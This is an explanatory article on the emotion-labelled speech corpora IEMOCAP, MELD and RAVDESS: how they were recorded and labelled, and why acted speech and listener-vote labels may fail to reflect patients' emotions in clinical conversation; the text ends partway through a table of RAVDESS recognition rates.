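# Emotion labels in IEMOCAP, MELD and RAVDESS, and their limits in clinical conversation

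## Speech emotion corpora and clinical conversation

Speech emotion recognition uses a voice recording, and sometimes its transcript, to predict the emotion a speaker conveys. *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health* (Jordan, Terrisse and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to the 1990s, when speech engineers began to look for statistical links between the sound of a voice and the speaker's emotional state. They wanted machines that would respond better to people. Health care, particularly mental health care, has since become a common reason for the research.

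Programs of this kind learn from corpora, which are collections of recordings prepared for research, usually with labels. Three English-language corpora come up often. IEMOCAP (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) contains about twelve hours of ten actors playing two-person scenes, some scripted and some improvised. MELD (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) consists of about 13,000 clips from the sitcom *Friends*, each given one of seven emotion labels. The speech part of *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) has 24 professional actors speaking two fixed sentences in eight emotional tones. None of the three contains a real patient talking to a clinician.

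### From waveform to predicted label

In one RAVDESS recording, a speaker says "Kids are talking by the door" in anger. A microphone turns the speech into a waveform, a series of numbers that trace the sound over time. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for emotion-recognition software, a three-second clip contains 48,000 numbers. The software reduces them to features, which are quantities more likely to bear on emotion. Many features describe prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech as distinct from its words. Because the words here are bland and stay the same whatever the emotion, the software has to rely almost entirely on prosody.

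*Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* (Major and Chatterjee, 2026) summarises earlier research, which found that angry speech is higher and more variable in pitch, louder and faster than neutral speech, while sad speech is lower in pitch, quieter and slower. Major and Chatterjee then measured all 1,440 spoken RAVDESS clips. At normal intensity, angry sentences varied more in pitch than sad ones, as expected. But sad sentences were not significantly longer than happy ones, possibly because the actors had worked to timing instructions. A program trained on these clips would therefore have little chance to learn that sadness slows speech.

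Designers of speech emotion recognition systems used to choose features by hand. Li's doctoral thesis, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2025), describes a gradual shift to neural networks that derive features directly from the waveform. Some systems add features from the transcript, such as the emotional tone of individual words.

In the last step, the program gives each emotion on its list a score and converts the scores into probabilities, usually with softmax, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the scores are 2 for anger, 1 for happiness, 0 for neutral and −1 for sadness, the probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the program's answer is "anger". *Speech- and Text-Based Emotion Recognition in Anesthesiology Residents*, a study of trainee anaesthetists in simulated emergencies,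 used a model of this type with eight emotions. The researchers labelled each segment with its most probable emotion and then counted how often each label occurred. This discards the other probabilities, so a segment with anger at 0.30 and the other seven emotions at 0.10 each would count the same as one with anger at 0.95.

The program's scores come from training on clips that people have already labeled. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal weights to bring its predictions closer to those labels. The program therefore links sounds to labels, and its scores reflect the speaker's state only as far as the labels do.

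Audio language models are a newer type of system that accepts sound as input and answers in text. In the standard design, as *CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a speech encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, an adapter converts those lists into the form in which a text model represents words, and the text model writes the reply. A user can therefore ask how distressed a speaker sounds, or why, without limiting the answer to a fixed list of emotions. Developers still use the older emotion corpora to train and test these models. Of the ten open models that *CBT-Audio* examined, three were documented as having emotion recognition data in their training, and five had an evaluation that included recognising emotion from speech. The paper names IEMOCAP, MELD and RAVDESS as examples of the corpora involved.

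### What carries a label

All three corpora assign emotion labels to utterances, which are short stretches of speech by one person. A turn is everything one speaker says before the other speaks, and it may contain several utterances. *Hybrid artificial intelligence framework for patient emotion recognition in dentistry* gives the example of a patient who is nervous about a procedure but glad that it can save the tooth. Splitting that turn in two gives one utterance of fear and one of happiness. The terms are used inconsistently, however. Busso and colleagues call the labelled segments of IEMOCAP turns, while the University of Southern California calls them utterances on its page *The Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture (IEMOCAP) Database*. "Utterances" fits better because the corpus makers split longer speeches into pieces.

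A categorical label is one emotion name from a fixed list. IEMOCAP's list contains anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, surprise, frustration, excitement, neutral and "other". A dimensional label is a rating on a scale. IEMOCAP has three scales, each from 1 to 5: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), activation (calm to excited, also called arousal) and dominance (weak to strong). Ratings can separate states that share a name. In Li's example, hot and cold anger both have low valence and high dominance, but hot anger has high activation and cold anger has low activation.

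A moment from one improvised IEMOCAP scene has both categorical and dimensional labels. A woman is about to tell a friend that she is getting married, and he responds to her excited opening with a single "What?", less than a second long. Three evaluators, who had both video and sound, labelled the word as happiness, surprise and excitement respectively. Two other evaluators both rated its valence at 4, on the pleasant side of the scale, but one rated its activation at 4 and the other at 2.

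Speech is acted when a performer portrays an emotion on request or in a role, and spontaneous when it serves the speaker's own purposes. By this definition, all three corpora are acted, including IEMOCAP's improvised scenes, which Busso and colleagues call "spontaneous" because the actors chose their own words. *iMiGUE-Speech* (2026) instead uses spontaneous speech from athletes' post-match interviews. It argues that emotion in such speech fluctuates subtly, and that ratings often capture this better than emotion names do.

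### Three kinds of clinical conversation

Clinical conversation is talk between a patient and a professional for the purpose of care. People may want quite different things from emotion software in different kinds of clinical conversation.

Psychotherapists have reason to track patients' emotions closely. *Therapist's Assessment of Their Patient's Session‐Level Emotional Processes* cites research in which these emotions contribute to the outcome of single sessions and of whole treatments. Hu and colleagues, who work on cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment aimed at unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour), stress that tone can change what words convey, as when a patient says "I'm fine" in a flat, withdrawn voice rather than a steady one. Software might mark where in a recorded session a patient's distress rose or fell, for the therapist to review or for a supervisor to discuss with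 a trainee. Evaluation now relies largely on symptom questionnaires and post-session assessments, according to *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, and neither gives a minute-by-minute record. Software might also follow progress less finely, from session to session. *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration* found a moderate correlation (−0.34) between sentiment scores computed from what was said in each session and clients' own reports of distress, with more negative talk going with more distress.

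A diagnostic interview has the narrower aim of establishing whether a person has a condition and how severe it is. Researchers often use recordings from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus–Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), which holds 193 semi-structured interviews of 5 to 20 minutes. The recordings come with scores from questionnaires on mood and psychological distress, but no emotion labels. Researchers hope to develop software that screens for depression, estimates suicide risk or shows whether a patient is improving between visits. Jordan and colleagues found 14 studies of voice and diagnosis that met their criteria, eight on depression or mood disorders, three on suicide risk and three on psychotic disorders. Many of these derive a diagnosis or severity score from acoustic features without identifying an emotion, an approach that Jordan and colleagues call indirect. One study followed depressed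 patients for 21 weeks and found that the pauses between interviewer and patient grew shorter as the depression eased. That may be useful to a psychiatrist, but it is evidence about an illness that lasts for weeks, and it does not show whether software can tell that a patient became frightened halfway through an answer.

Medical consultations are mostly about the body, and emotion comes up in passing. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) give clinicians' reasons for caring about it. Patients and relatives seldom state their distress outright, tired or hurried doctors miss it, and unaddressed distress is a major source of complaints and lawsuits. Software could flag the moments that doctors miss. Researchers on breast cancer consultations already look for emotional moments by hand. *Examining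 the role of pre‐visit anxiety on patient uncertainty* counts "empathic opportunities", statements in which a patient directly expresses an emotion such as fear or relief, and records whether the doctor acknowledged them. Most consultations had one to three of these opportunities.

A program could find many such statements in a transcript, since the emotion is in the words. The reason to analyse the voice is to detect what the words don't convey. *Identifying emotional variations in Spanish oncology patients during treatment decision consultations*, which used transcripts, lists level of activation, irony and sarcasm among the things it could not capture.

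### What a good score might fail to show

Researchers often justify work on emotion recognition by its possible use in care, but test it on acted speech. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) read 88 papers from the field, most of them from speech conferences, and found IEMOCAP in 41% of them. Sixteen papers gave health care as a motive, almost always mental health, and eleven of those evaluated their systems on almost entirely acted speech. Sixteen is a small number. Wong and colleagues also grant that research need not match deployment in every detail and that shared tests have usually helped a field to advance. But before the software reaches a clinic, someone has to establish whether a good score on these corpora shows that a model can follow a patient's emotion.

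Training on acted speech might still help a system recognize emotion in clinical conversation. Busso and colleagues argue that experienced actors can produce realistic emotion when they are engaged in a dialogue and given a suitable method, and they designed IEMOCAP on that principle. At least one health product has been trained partly on acted speech. *Reliability, validity, and correlates of an AI voice emotion recognition app* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a phone app trained first on RAVDESS and then on 13,075 recordings of natural Mandarin speech. In the test, 349 nurses each talked to the app for at least a minute. Its readings of anger, fear, happiness and sadness correlated at 0.41 to 0.47 with questionnaires on anger, stress, happiness and depression. These correlations are respectable for such short samples, but they mean that the two measures share only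 about a fifth of their variation. The result also provides little evidence about RAVDESS alone, because the app was trained on natural speech as well, and the nurses were speaking to an app rather than to a clinician.

The answer could be no for three separate reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Clinical speech may differ from the speech in these corpora. Yeung and colleagues describe outpatient talk as unscripted, emotionally subtle, mostly neutral and recorded over hospital noise. Major and Chatterjee warn that the acted cues in RAVDESS may be exaggerated. A model trained on actors performing fury in a quiet studio may fail to detect a patient's irritation. If this were the only problem, more training on clinical recordings might fix it.

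An emotion label for speech can refer to what the speaker meant to convey (intended emotion), what listeners heard (perceived emotion) or what the speaker experienced (felt emotion). Wong and colleagues point out that people other than the speaker often label or validate these corpora, so a model trained on them predicts how third parties perceive a speaker. If a frightened patient keeps a steady voice, listeners may hear calm and choose the label "neutral", and a model that reproduces this label will be wrong about what the patient feels. The available labels can also be a poor fit. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that worry, distress and the flat manner that comes with pain do not map cleanly onto the basic emotions. Clinical recordings would not solve these problems if people labelled them in the same way.

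Overall accuracy, the share of all utterances a program classifies correctly, may hide its failure to recognise less common emotions. If a consultation has 100 utterances, 90 neutral and 10 fearful, a program that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 90%. Average recall is the share of each emotion's utterances that the program finds, averaged across emotions with equal weight. Here it is 50%, because the program finds all of the neutral utterances and none of the fearful ones. Yeung and colleagues found a similar pattern in the spine clinic, where the models they tested recognised most neutral speech but almost no sadness, fear or anger. Average recall exposes this problem without new recordings, but it does not improve a program's ability to recognise fear.

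## How the recordings were made

IEMOCAP's actors performed with a partner, while RAVDESS's actors performed alone in a studio. MELD uses existing recordings.

### IEMOCAP

After auditions, Busso and colleagues chose seven professional actors and three senior drama students from the University of Southern California. They worked in five pairs of one woman and one man, each in a session of about six hours.

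About half the corpus comes from plays. The team read more than a hundred ten-minute plays and picked three with one female and one male role that covered the emotions they wanted: happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state. The actors memorised the plays and rehearsed them with an experienced director, who watched for exaggeration and caricature.

The other half is improvised. Busso and colleagues wrote eight scenarios, drawing on earlier research in which people recalled what had made them feel a certain emotion. They gave each actor a target emotion in advance, but the actors chose their own words. In one scenario, an airline has lost a passenger's new bag, which cost more than $150 and held important things, and is offering $50. The passenger's target is anger, and the airline employee, whose target is neutral, tries to calm the passenger. In another, one actor is sad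 because a close friend has died of cancer, a year after the diagnosis, and the other actor, again neutral, tries to offer support.

None of the eight scenarios has fear as a target, and fear and disgust each make up less than 1% of the turns whose emotion the evaluators agreed on. A model trained on IEMOCAP therefore gets almost no examples of fear, which is common before surgery or a diagnosis.

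Busso and colleagues also wanted to study faces and gestures, so they stuck 53 small markers on one actor's face, and more on the head and hands, for cameras to track. The cameras could follow only one person at a time, so after a rest the team put markers on the other actor and the pair performed everything again. The actors sat about three metres apart, each with a directional microphone. The actors told the team that none of this kept them from speaking naturally.

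The team divided the twelve hours of recordings into 10,039 turns, 5,255 from the plays and 4,784 from the improvised scenes. The turns average 11.4 words, close to the 12.3 in a well-known corpus of real telephone conversations.

### RAVDESS

Livingstone and Russo wanted clips for controlled experiments as well as for machine learning. They auditioned 58 actors in Toronto and kept the 24 with the best ratings for accuracy, intensity and genuineness. The twelve women and twelve men were 21 to 33 years old and spoke English as their first language, with a neutral North American accent.

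Each RAVDESS actor spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised and disgusted tones. Livingstone and Russo included calm because actors are often unsure how to perform "neutral", and listeners sometimes hear the result as slightly negative. Every tone except neutral has a normal and a strong version, and the actors recorded each sentence twice in every version. This gives 60 utterances per actor, four of them neutral, and 1,440 across the 24 actors. The dataset includes each utterance as video with sound, video without sound, and sound alone, for a total of 4,320 speech files.

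Each sentence occurs equally often in every emotion, which separates prosody from words. Hearing "dogs", for example, gives no clue to the label. The two sentences also have the same number of syllables, and their words are about equally common and familiar. Every actor performs every emotion, so a naturally high or low voice gives no clue either.

*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two audio language models on 35 emotion corpora with varied instructions. Asking for a transcript before the emotion lowered one model's scores on 22 of the 28 acted corpora, where the words are usually fixed, and the other's on 25. On the seven corpora from broadcasts, podcasts and online media, it raised the first model's scores in six cases but lowered the second's in all seven. Transcribing first therefore seems to distract these models when the words carry no information about the emotion,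 and it doesn't always help even when they do.

People in conversation convey emotion through words and tone together. The drawback of the RAVDESS design is that a model trained only on its recordings is not trained to weigh one against the other.

Livingstone and Russo tried to get real feeling from their actors. They described a situation for each emotion and intensity, and gave the actors as long as they needed to work themselves into the state, using whatever technique they had learned. They asked the actors to experience the emotion "physically and mentally", and recorded each emotion in one block so that the actors could stay in it. The actors had less freedom in their delivery. The sentence and the emotion appeared on a screen, a four-beat count followed, and then a green circle appeared as the cue to speak.

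The RAVDESS actors could repeat a sentence until they were satisfied, and they got feedback when both operators found a take ambiguous. Three investigators then reviewed all the takes and kept the two that conveyed the intended emotion and intensity most clearly in face and voice. This suits experimental stimuli, but it filters out ambiguous expressions, which are frequent in everyday speech. Nearly half of the remaining clips (28 of each actor's 60) are at the strong intensity.

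### MELD

MELD is based on EmotionLines, a text-only corpus whose makers collected dialogues from *Friends*, sorted them by length into four groups spanning 5 to 24 utterances, and drew 250 at random from each.

To add sound and picture, Poria and colleagues looked up each line in the show's subtitle files, which give start and end times. They required the times within each dialogue to increase and all its lines to come from one scene. These checks exposed mistakes in EmotionLines, including a dialogue that joined four lines from the sixth season to three from the fifth. Subtitles also tend to put two people's lines on screen together. For example, "Chris says they're closing down the bar" and "No way!" shared one span of less than three seconds. To find where one speaker stopped and the other began, they used Gentle, a program that matches a transcript to a soundtrack word by word. The finished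 corpus has 1,433 dialogues and 13,708 utterances.

Because the source is a sitcom, the lines are jokes or lead up to jokes, and the delivery often contradicts the words. In an example from Poria and colleagues, a character says "Great, now he is waving back" with a flat tone and a frown, and the line is labeled disgust. Patients can be sarcastic too, but their speech is seldom scripted.

MELD's training set has 260 speakers, but most of the lines belong to the six main characters of Friends, who also appear in the test set. A model can therefore score well partly by learning how these six actors sound when they are surprised or annoyed, which won't help it with unfamiliar speakers.

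The soundtrack of *Friends* includes audience laughter, and Poria and colleagues do not describe any attempt to remove it. The laughter can cover the end of a line. It also follows whatever the audience found funny, which may be a character's misery, so a model could easily learn to associate it with the wrong emotion.

It is hard to tell how much harm this does. In the original tests, a model had an overall F-score of 57 out of 100 when it used only the transcript and 42 when it used only the sound. The F-score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The gap was widest for joy, at 50 against 13. Laughter and comic delivery might make joy harder to detect from sound, but crude acoustic features might also explain the gap, and Poria and colleagues called for better ones.

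### Comparison with other corpora

Four other corpora are useful for comparison. EMO-DB is an older German collection. CREMA-D was made in a similar way to RAVDESS but with many more actors. MSP-IMPROV puts fixed sentences into two-person scenes, so that the words stay the same but the actor has a reason to say them. MSP-Podcast contains excerpts from podcasts and is the only one of the seven that does not rely on actors. The figures for CREMA-D and MSP-IMPROV are from Livingstone and Russo, and those for MSP-Podcast are from Zhang and colleagues. The number of EMO-DB clips is from *Implementing machine learning techniques for continuous emotion prediction*; a 2025 version of EMO-DB is somewhat larger.

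| Corpus | Speakers | Source of the speech | Emotion labels | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors | Memorised plays and improvised scenes, in pairs | 10, including "other" | 10,039 |
| RAVDESS | 24 actors | Two fixed sentences, each actor alone | 8 | 1,440 |
| MELD | Cast of *Friends* (260 speakers in the training part) | Scripted television comedy | 7 | 13,708 |
| EMO-DB | 10 actors | Fixed German sentences | 7 | 535 |
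| CREMA-D | 91 actors | Twelve fixed sentences | 6 | 7,442 |
| MSP-IMPROV | 12 actors | Fifteen fixed sentences within two-person scenes | 4 | 7,818 |
| MSP-Podcast | 3,711 podcast speakers | Podcasts | 8 | 212,801 |

MSP-Podcast has about 324 hours of labelled speech, some 27 times as much as IEMOCAP, and the relative difference in the number of speakers is even larger. A large corpus therefore does not need actors. But podcast speakers know they have an audience, and they talk about what they have chosen to make public. Their situation is quite different from that of a patient describing a symptom to a doctor for the first time.

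Researchers classify these recordings differently. Poria and colleagues list both IEMOCAP and MELD as acted. Zhang and colleagues put IEMOCAP under "acted" but MELD under "in-the-wild", along with the podcasts. *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software that assesses health from speech, uses RAVDESS to represent acted emotion and IEMOCAP to represent "naturalistic" emotion. A system reported to work on naturalistic speech may therefore have been tested on speech acted by drama students.

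### Does acted emotion sound different?

These corpora are acted, which would matter little if actors reproduced everyday emotion faithfully. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, tested whether they do, using 1,877 single-sentence clips, some acted and some spontaneous, from 23 datasets in five European languages. Six raters first judged how emotional every clip sounded, on a scale from 0 to 4. The acted clips averaged 1.58 and the spontaneous ones 1.28. The acted clips sounded more intense, as critics of acted speech had said, but not by much, and most clips of both kinds were mild.

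Acted speech might sound fake simply because it is more intense, so the researchers next selected 117 clips in which acted and spontaneous speech had the same spread of intensity. They asked 32 students to rate, again from 0 to 4, whether the speaker was experiencing a genuine emotion. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and acted clips 2.66. Intensity did not explain the difference, since listeners found the most intense clips slightly more genuine than the rest. The genuineness ratings that Livingstone and Russo collected for RAVDESS were also higher for more intense clips. On a five-point scale, listeners who had only the sound gave the strong versions 3.51 and the normal ones 3.12.

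This comparison is weakened by the fact that the acted and spontaneous clips came from different datasets and had different words. Among the most intense clips, the words of the spontaneous ones revealed more about the emotion (1.52 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 4), and their sound quality was worse. Juslin and colleagues told listeners to ignore the words, and found that neither words nor sound quality correlated with how genuine a clip seemed. This makes the result more credible but not conclusive.

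They also measured 13 acoustic features in 428 clips. Any two groups of speakers will differ in features such as average pitch, so they compared how each emotion changed the voice in actors and in people who were not acting. The changes were similar for most features, but the pattern differed for five of the 13 in mildly emotional clips and for three in moderately emotional ones. For instance, mildly happy actors varied their pitch more than mildly happy people who were not acting, and mildly angry actors spoke more slowly than mildly angry people who were not. There were too few intense spontaneous clips to make the same comparison for strong emotion. On this evidence, a model trained on actors should learn many patterns that also hold for other speakers, along with some that do not.

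A German group dealt with the problem of different words by having performers repeat what people had said in radio interviews. *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures* (Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues, 2013) used 80 short segments from interviews with people in highly emotional situations, such as parents whose child had died or lottery winners. Forty-two performers, most of them professional actors, received a transcript and a description of the situation and performed the passage in their own way, without hearing the original. The researchers then extracted the same few words from both versions, choosing words that did not reveal the emotion. One segment, from a sad interview, was "I have known him for 43 years".

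The 120 listeners, in Germany, Romania and Indonesia, could barely tell the acted recordings from the real ones. They were right 58.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But in all three countries, they identified anger better when it was acted and sadness better when it was real. A model trained on actors may therefore get unusually clear examples of anger and rather poor ones of sadness, which is probably the more important of the two in mental health care.

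*Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* (Jürgens, Grass and colleagues, 2015) describes a second experiment, which added versions by 39 people without professional training. The 128 listeners again did little better than chance, at 59.8%. They recognised the professionals as acting 57.5% of the time and the untrained performers 49.1%. Pitch nevertheless varied more in the performed versions, by about 31 Hz for the professionals and 33 Hz for the untrained performers, compared with 23 Hz in the real radio interviews. The researchers point out that this difference might come from reading rather than acting, because the performers had not learned their lines by heart.

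Different tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Juslin and colleagues. The radio segments lasted about two seconds and contained no helpful words, and listeners had to give a verdict on each one. Averages over many graded ratings can reveal a small, consistent difference that hardly shows in single verdicts. If acted speech has livelier pitch, a model can learn to rely on that difference whether or not people notice it.

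The difference extends beyond speech. In *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying*, listeners rated acted laughs and sobs as less authentic, less contagious and less arousing than real ones.

The last experiment by Juslin and colleagues suggests that intensity may be a bigger problem than acting. They played 60 spontaneous clips to 17 students, who chose one of eight emotions or "other emotion" for each. On average, 72% of the students chose the most popular answer for the most intense clips, and 46% did for the mildest. Random guessing would give each answer 11%, although the most popular answer will always get more than that. People can often name a strong emotion in a stranger's voice, whether or not the speaker is acting, but they disagree more about mild ones.

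Most emotion in a clinic is mild. The furious passenger in IEMOCAP and the strong-intensity recordings in RAVDESS might therefore cause a model to misclassify patients' emotions, even if every actor had been sincere. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used recordings of patients.

### The case for using actors

Strong emotion is rare in spontaneous speech, so a researcher who records real conversations may collect hours of neutral talk for every minute of anger. Juslin and colleagues report that some of the supposedly emotional spontaneous clips they obtained contained no emotion. *Good vibrations*, a review of how people express positive emotions with the voice, adds that acted speech gives more experimental control and more accurate acoustic measurements. Unlike people in ordinary conversation, actors can be asked to repeat a sentence such as "Dogs are sitting by the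 door" in eight different emotions.

Actors can also give consent, and researchers can share the recordings. Everyone who performed for RAVDESS consented in writing, and anyone can download the corpus free for non-commercial use. Recordings of other people are much harder to share. Juslin and colleagues identified 45 datasets that might have suited their study and obtained usable recordings from 23. Some researchers did not reply, and others could not share their material because of copyright or privacy. Jürgens and colleagues did not know who the people in the radio interviews were, so they could not ask for permission. They considered the use acceptable because the clips were too short to identify anyone, a reason that would not apply to an hour of psychotherapy.

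Researchers can try to provoke real emotion instead, but this often involves deception. Jordan and colleagues describe a corpus of German children talking to a robot that they believed was acting by itself, though a person was secretly controlling it. This deception was probably harmless, but provoking real grief or terror by similar means would be much harder to justify.

In *Recording audio-visual emotional databases from actors*, Busso and Narayanan accept that models trained on acted speech have done poorly on real speech, but blame the way researchers have used actors. In most older corpora, people with little or no acting experience read out short sentences, with no story and nobody to talk to. Actors train instead to play a character in a situation, with a partner, after rehearsal. Busso and Narayanan therefore recommend using experienced actors, dialogue, and a context that fits the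 emotion. Even a fixed sentence can have a context. For "That dress came from Asia", the actor could imagine missing her native country (sadness), receiving a present (happiness) or discovering a theft (anger).

By these standards, RAVDESS does fairly well on preparation, since its actors had training and a situation to imagine, but badly on dialogue, since they spoke single sentences to a camera. IEMOCAP meets every recommendation, but Busso and Narayanan derived their advice from making it, so it is not independent evidence that the advice works. Busso and Narayanan say that its emotions are closer to natural ones than those of earlier corpora, but they offer no direct comparison with spontaneous speech, and they acknowledge that the link between acting and real life "still needs to be clearly established".

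The experiments with radio interviews come closer to testing Busso and Narayanan's advice, with mixed results. The performers had a situation, a full passage of text and time to prepare, much as the two recommend, and listeners could hardly tell their speech from the authentic recordings. This supports the idea that context matters. But listeners mistook untrained performers' speech for authentic more often than professionals', so the insistence on experienced actors looks doubtful. Jürgens and colleagues suspect that stage training audibly affects how actors articulate.

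Juslin and colleagues take a middle position. They think acted speech can be good enough for research if listeners cannot tell it from spontaneous speech and its acoustic patterns match those of spontaneous speech for the same emotion. The RAVDESS and IEMOCAP teams did only part of this checking. Livingstone and Russo asked raters how genuine each RAVDESS clip seemed, but gave them no real emotion to compare it with. Busso and colleagues reported that the spread of IEMOCAP's valence, activation and dominance ratings looked similar to that of a spontaneous corpus, but this is weak evidence that any particular angry turn sounds like real anger.

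Even a corpus that passed both checks could leave out hidden emotion, which matters in a clinic. An actor portraying sadness tries to make it audible, while a patient may try to hide it out of embarrassment or to spare a relative in the room. Good actors can play someone who hides a feeling, and Busso and Narayanan's advice doesn't rule this out, but none of IEMOCAP's eight scenarios requires it.

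## How listeners' votes become one label

In IEMOCAP and MELD, viewers voted on the emotion in each clip, and the emotion with the most votes became the label. In RAVDESS, the label is the emotion the actor was told to perform.

### IEMOCAP

Busso and colleagues gave their actors target emotions but did not use these as labels, because an actor may not convey the intended emotion and viewers may interpret the same performance differently. They instead recruited six students who spoke fluent English and had three of them label each turn. The students worked in sessions of about 45 minutes and watched the turns of a dialogue in order, with picture and sound. They therefore had visual cues and context from earlier turns, which a model that receives one sound clip lacks.

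The five target emotions did not cover everything the actors had expressed, so the list grew to nine emotions plus "other". A shorter list would have described the turns badly, but the students would have agreed less often on a longer one. They could choose several emotions for a mixed turn, though the team preferred that they choose one.

Each turn was labeled with the emotion that got the most votes, and turns with a tie for first place were left unlabeled. Under this rule, 74.6% of the turns received a label. The share was 83.1% in the improvised scenes and 66.9% in the plays, where the characters move gradually from one emotion to another as the story develops.

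Most winning labels had a dissenting vote. A label normally needs two of the three votes (67%) to win, and the winning labels' average share was only 72%. On turns labelled anger, 17% of the votes were for frustration, and on turns labelled frustration, 11% were for anger. On turns labelled happiness, 18% were for excitement, and on turns labelled excitement, 16% were for happiness. Some viewers also heard frustration in turns labelled neutral, where it received 13% of the votes.

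IEMOCAP's two evaluators rated valence fairly consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect consistency. Alpha was only 0.61 for both activation and dominance. It seems easier to agree on whether an emotion is pleasant than on how excited the speaker is.

### Fleiss' kappa

Two people who label clips at random will sometimes agree, and they will agree often if one label is very common. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

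κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the raw agreement, meaning the share of pairs of raters who chose the same label, averaged over all clips. Three raters make three pairs, so a unanimous clip scores 1, a two-to-one vote scores 1/3, and three different labels score 0. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each label's share of all the votes and adding up the squares. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. On the scale that Livingstone and Russo use, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

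Busso and colleagues published the votes for eleven successive turns of the improvised scene in which a woman tells a friend that she is getting married. For nine of those turns, each of the three students chose only one emotion label.

| Votes on the turn | Number of turns | Agreeing pairs per turn | Agreeing pairs if happiness and excitement are merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement, excitement, excitement | 3 | 3 | 3 |
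| Happiness, surprise, excitement | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Happiness, neutral, neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Happiness, surprise, surprise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Happiness, happiness, excitement | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Happiness, excitement, excitement | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Nine turns give 27 pairs, of which 13 agree, so P is 13/27, or 0.48. Of the 27 votes, 14 were for excitement, 7 for happiness, 4 for surprise and 2 for neutral. Pₑ is therefore (14/27)² + (7/27)² + (4/27)² + (2/27)², which is 0.36. Kappa is (0.48 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.19. The students agreed in nearly half of the pairs, but chance alone would have produced much of that agreement because excitement took more than half of the votes.

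Two of the nine turns in the table, "What?" and "Oh, no way", have no winner because happiness, surprise and excitement got one vote each. In each of the two turns outside the table, one student chose excitement, one chose happiness and one chose both, so the two emotions tied at two votes. Four of the eleven turns therefore get no label, although the scene is clearly happy.

Many researchers merge happiness and excitement when they prepare IEMOCAP for testing. In the nine turns, this raises the number of agreeing pairs to 19 and P to 0.70. But 21 of the 27 votes are now the same, so Pₑ rises to 0.63, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is still 0.19. Both lost turns in the table and the two outside it become "happy", so the clips can be kept. The merged label for "What?" leaves out the surprise that one of the three viewers heard.

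Kappa is 0.27 for the whole corpus and 0.40 for the turns where one label got the most votes. The second figure is necessarily higher because it leaves out the turns with the most disagreement. Busso and colleagues then merged happiness with excitement and put fear, disgust and surprise under "other", which raised the two values to 0.35 and 0.48. Merging helped here because happiness and excitement make up only a fifth to a quarter of the labelled turns, so chance agreement rose much less than in the wedding scene.

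### MELD

The *Friends* dialogues in MELD were first labelled for an earlier dataset, EmotionLines. Five workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labelled each line from the transcript alone, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.34. For 2,772 of about 14,500 lines, they agreed that there was some emotion but not on which one, so those lines were labelled "non-neutral".

Poria and colleagues had three graduate students relabel every line while watching the video clip, and kept any label that got at least two votes. Kappa rose to 0.43, which they attribute to the picture and sound. Some individual lines support this explanation. "This guy fell asleep!" had been labeled "non-neutral", but the clip has an angry face and a high-pitched voice, and the new label is anger. The number of anger labels in the training set more than doubled, from 524 to 1,109.

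MELD added video, but it also used different raters, three instead of five, and removed "non-neutral" from the list of labels. A majority is easier to reach with three raters, who need two matching votes, than with five, who need three. Poria and colleagues compare their kappa of 0.43 with 0.4 for IEMOCAP, but the IEMOCAP figure covers only turns where one label won the vote. Kappa for all IEMOCAP turns is 0.27.

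The students gave three different labels to 89 lines, and Poria and colleagues removed these lines along with the eleven dialogues that contained them. One example is "You know? Forget it!", which got one vote each for sadness, disgust and anger. The same line nevertheless appears in their sample of the finished corpus, labelled sadness. Fewer than 1% of lines were lost in this way, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are. A rough calculation from the kappa and the mix of final labels suggests that about six in ten of the remaining lines had a two-to-one vote.

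### RAVDESS

RAVDESS labels each clip with the emotion the actor was told to express, so its labels don't depend on listeners' votes. Livingstone and Russo recruited 247 students to check whether people recognised the intended emotion. Each clip got ten ratings, and the students could answer "None of these are correct". Livingstone and Russo counted an answer as correct if it matched the actor's instruction, and treated calm and neutral as interchangeable because they sound so similar.

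For speech, 72% of the answers were correct overall. The figure was 80% for video with sound but 62% for sound alone, the version that matters for speech emotion recognition. Kappa for sound alone was 0.41 at normal intensity and 0.52 at strong intensity. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between emotions.

| Intended emotion | Sound alone, normal | Sound alone, strong | Video with sound, normal | Video with sound, strong |
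|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91% | – | 88% | – |
| Calm | 79% | 75% | 73% | 72% |
| Surprised | 62% | 74% | 82% | 86% |
| Angry | 59% | 91% | 75% | 94% |
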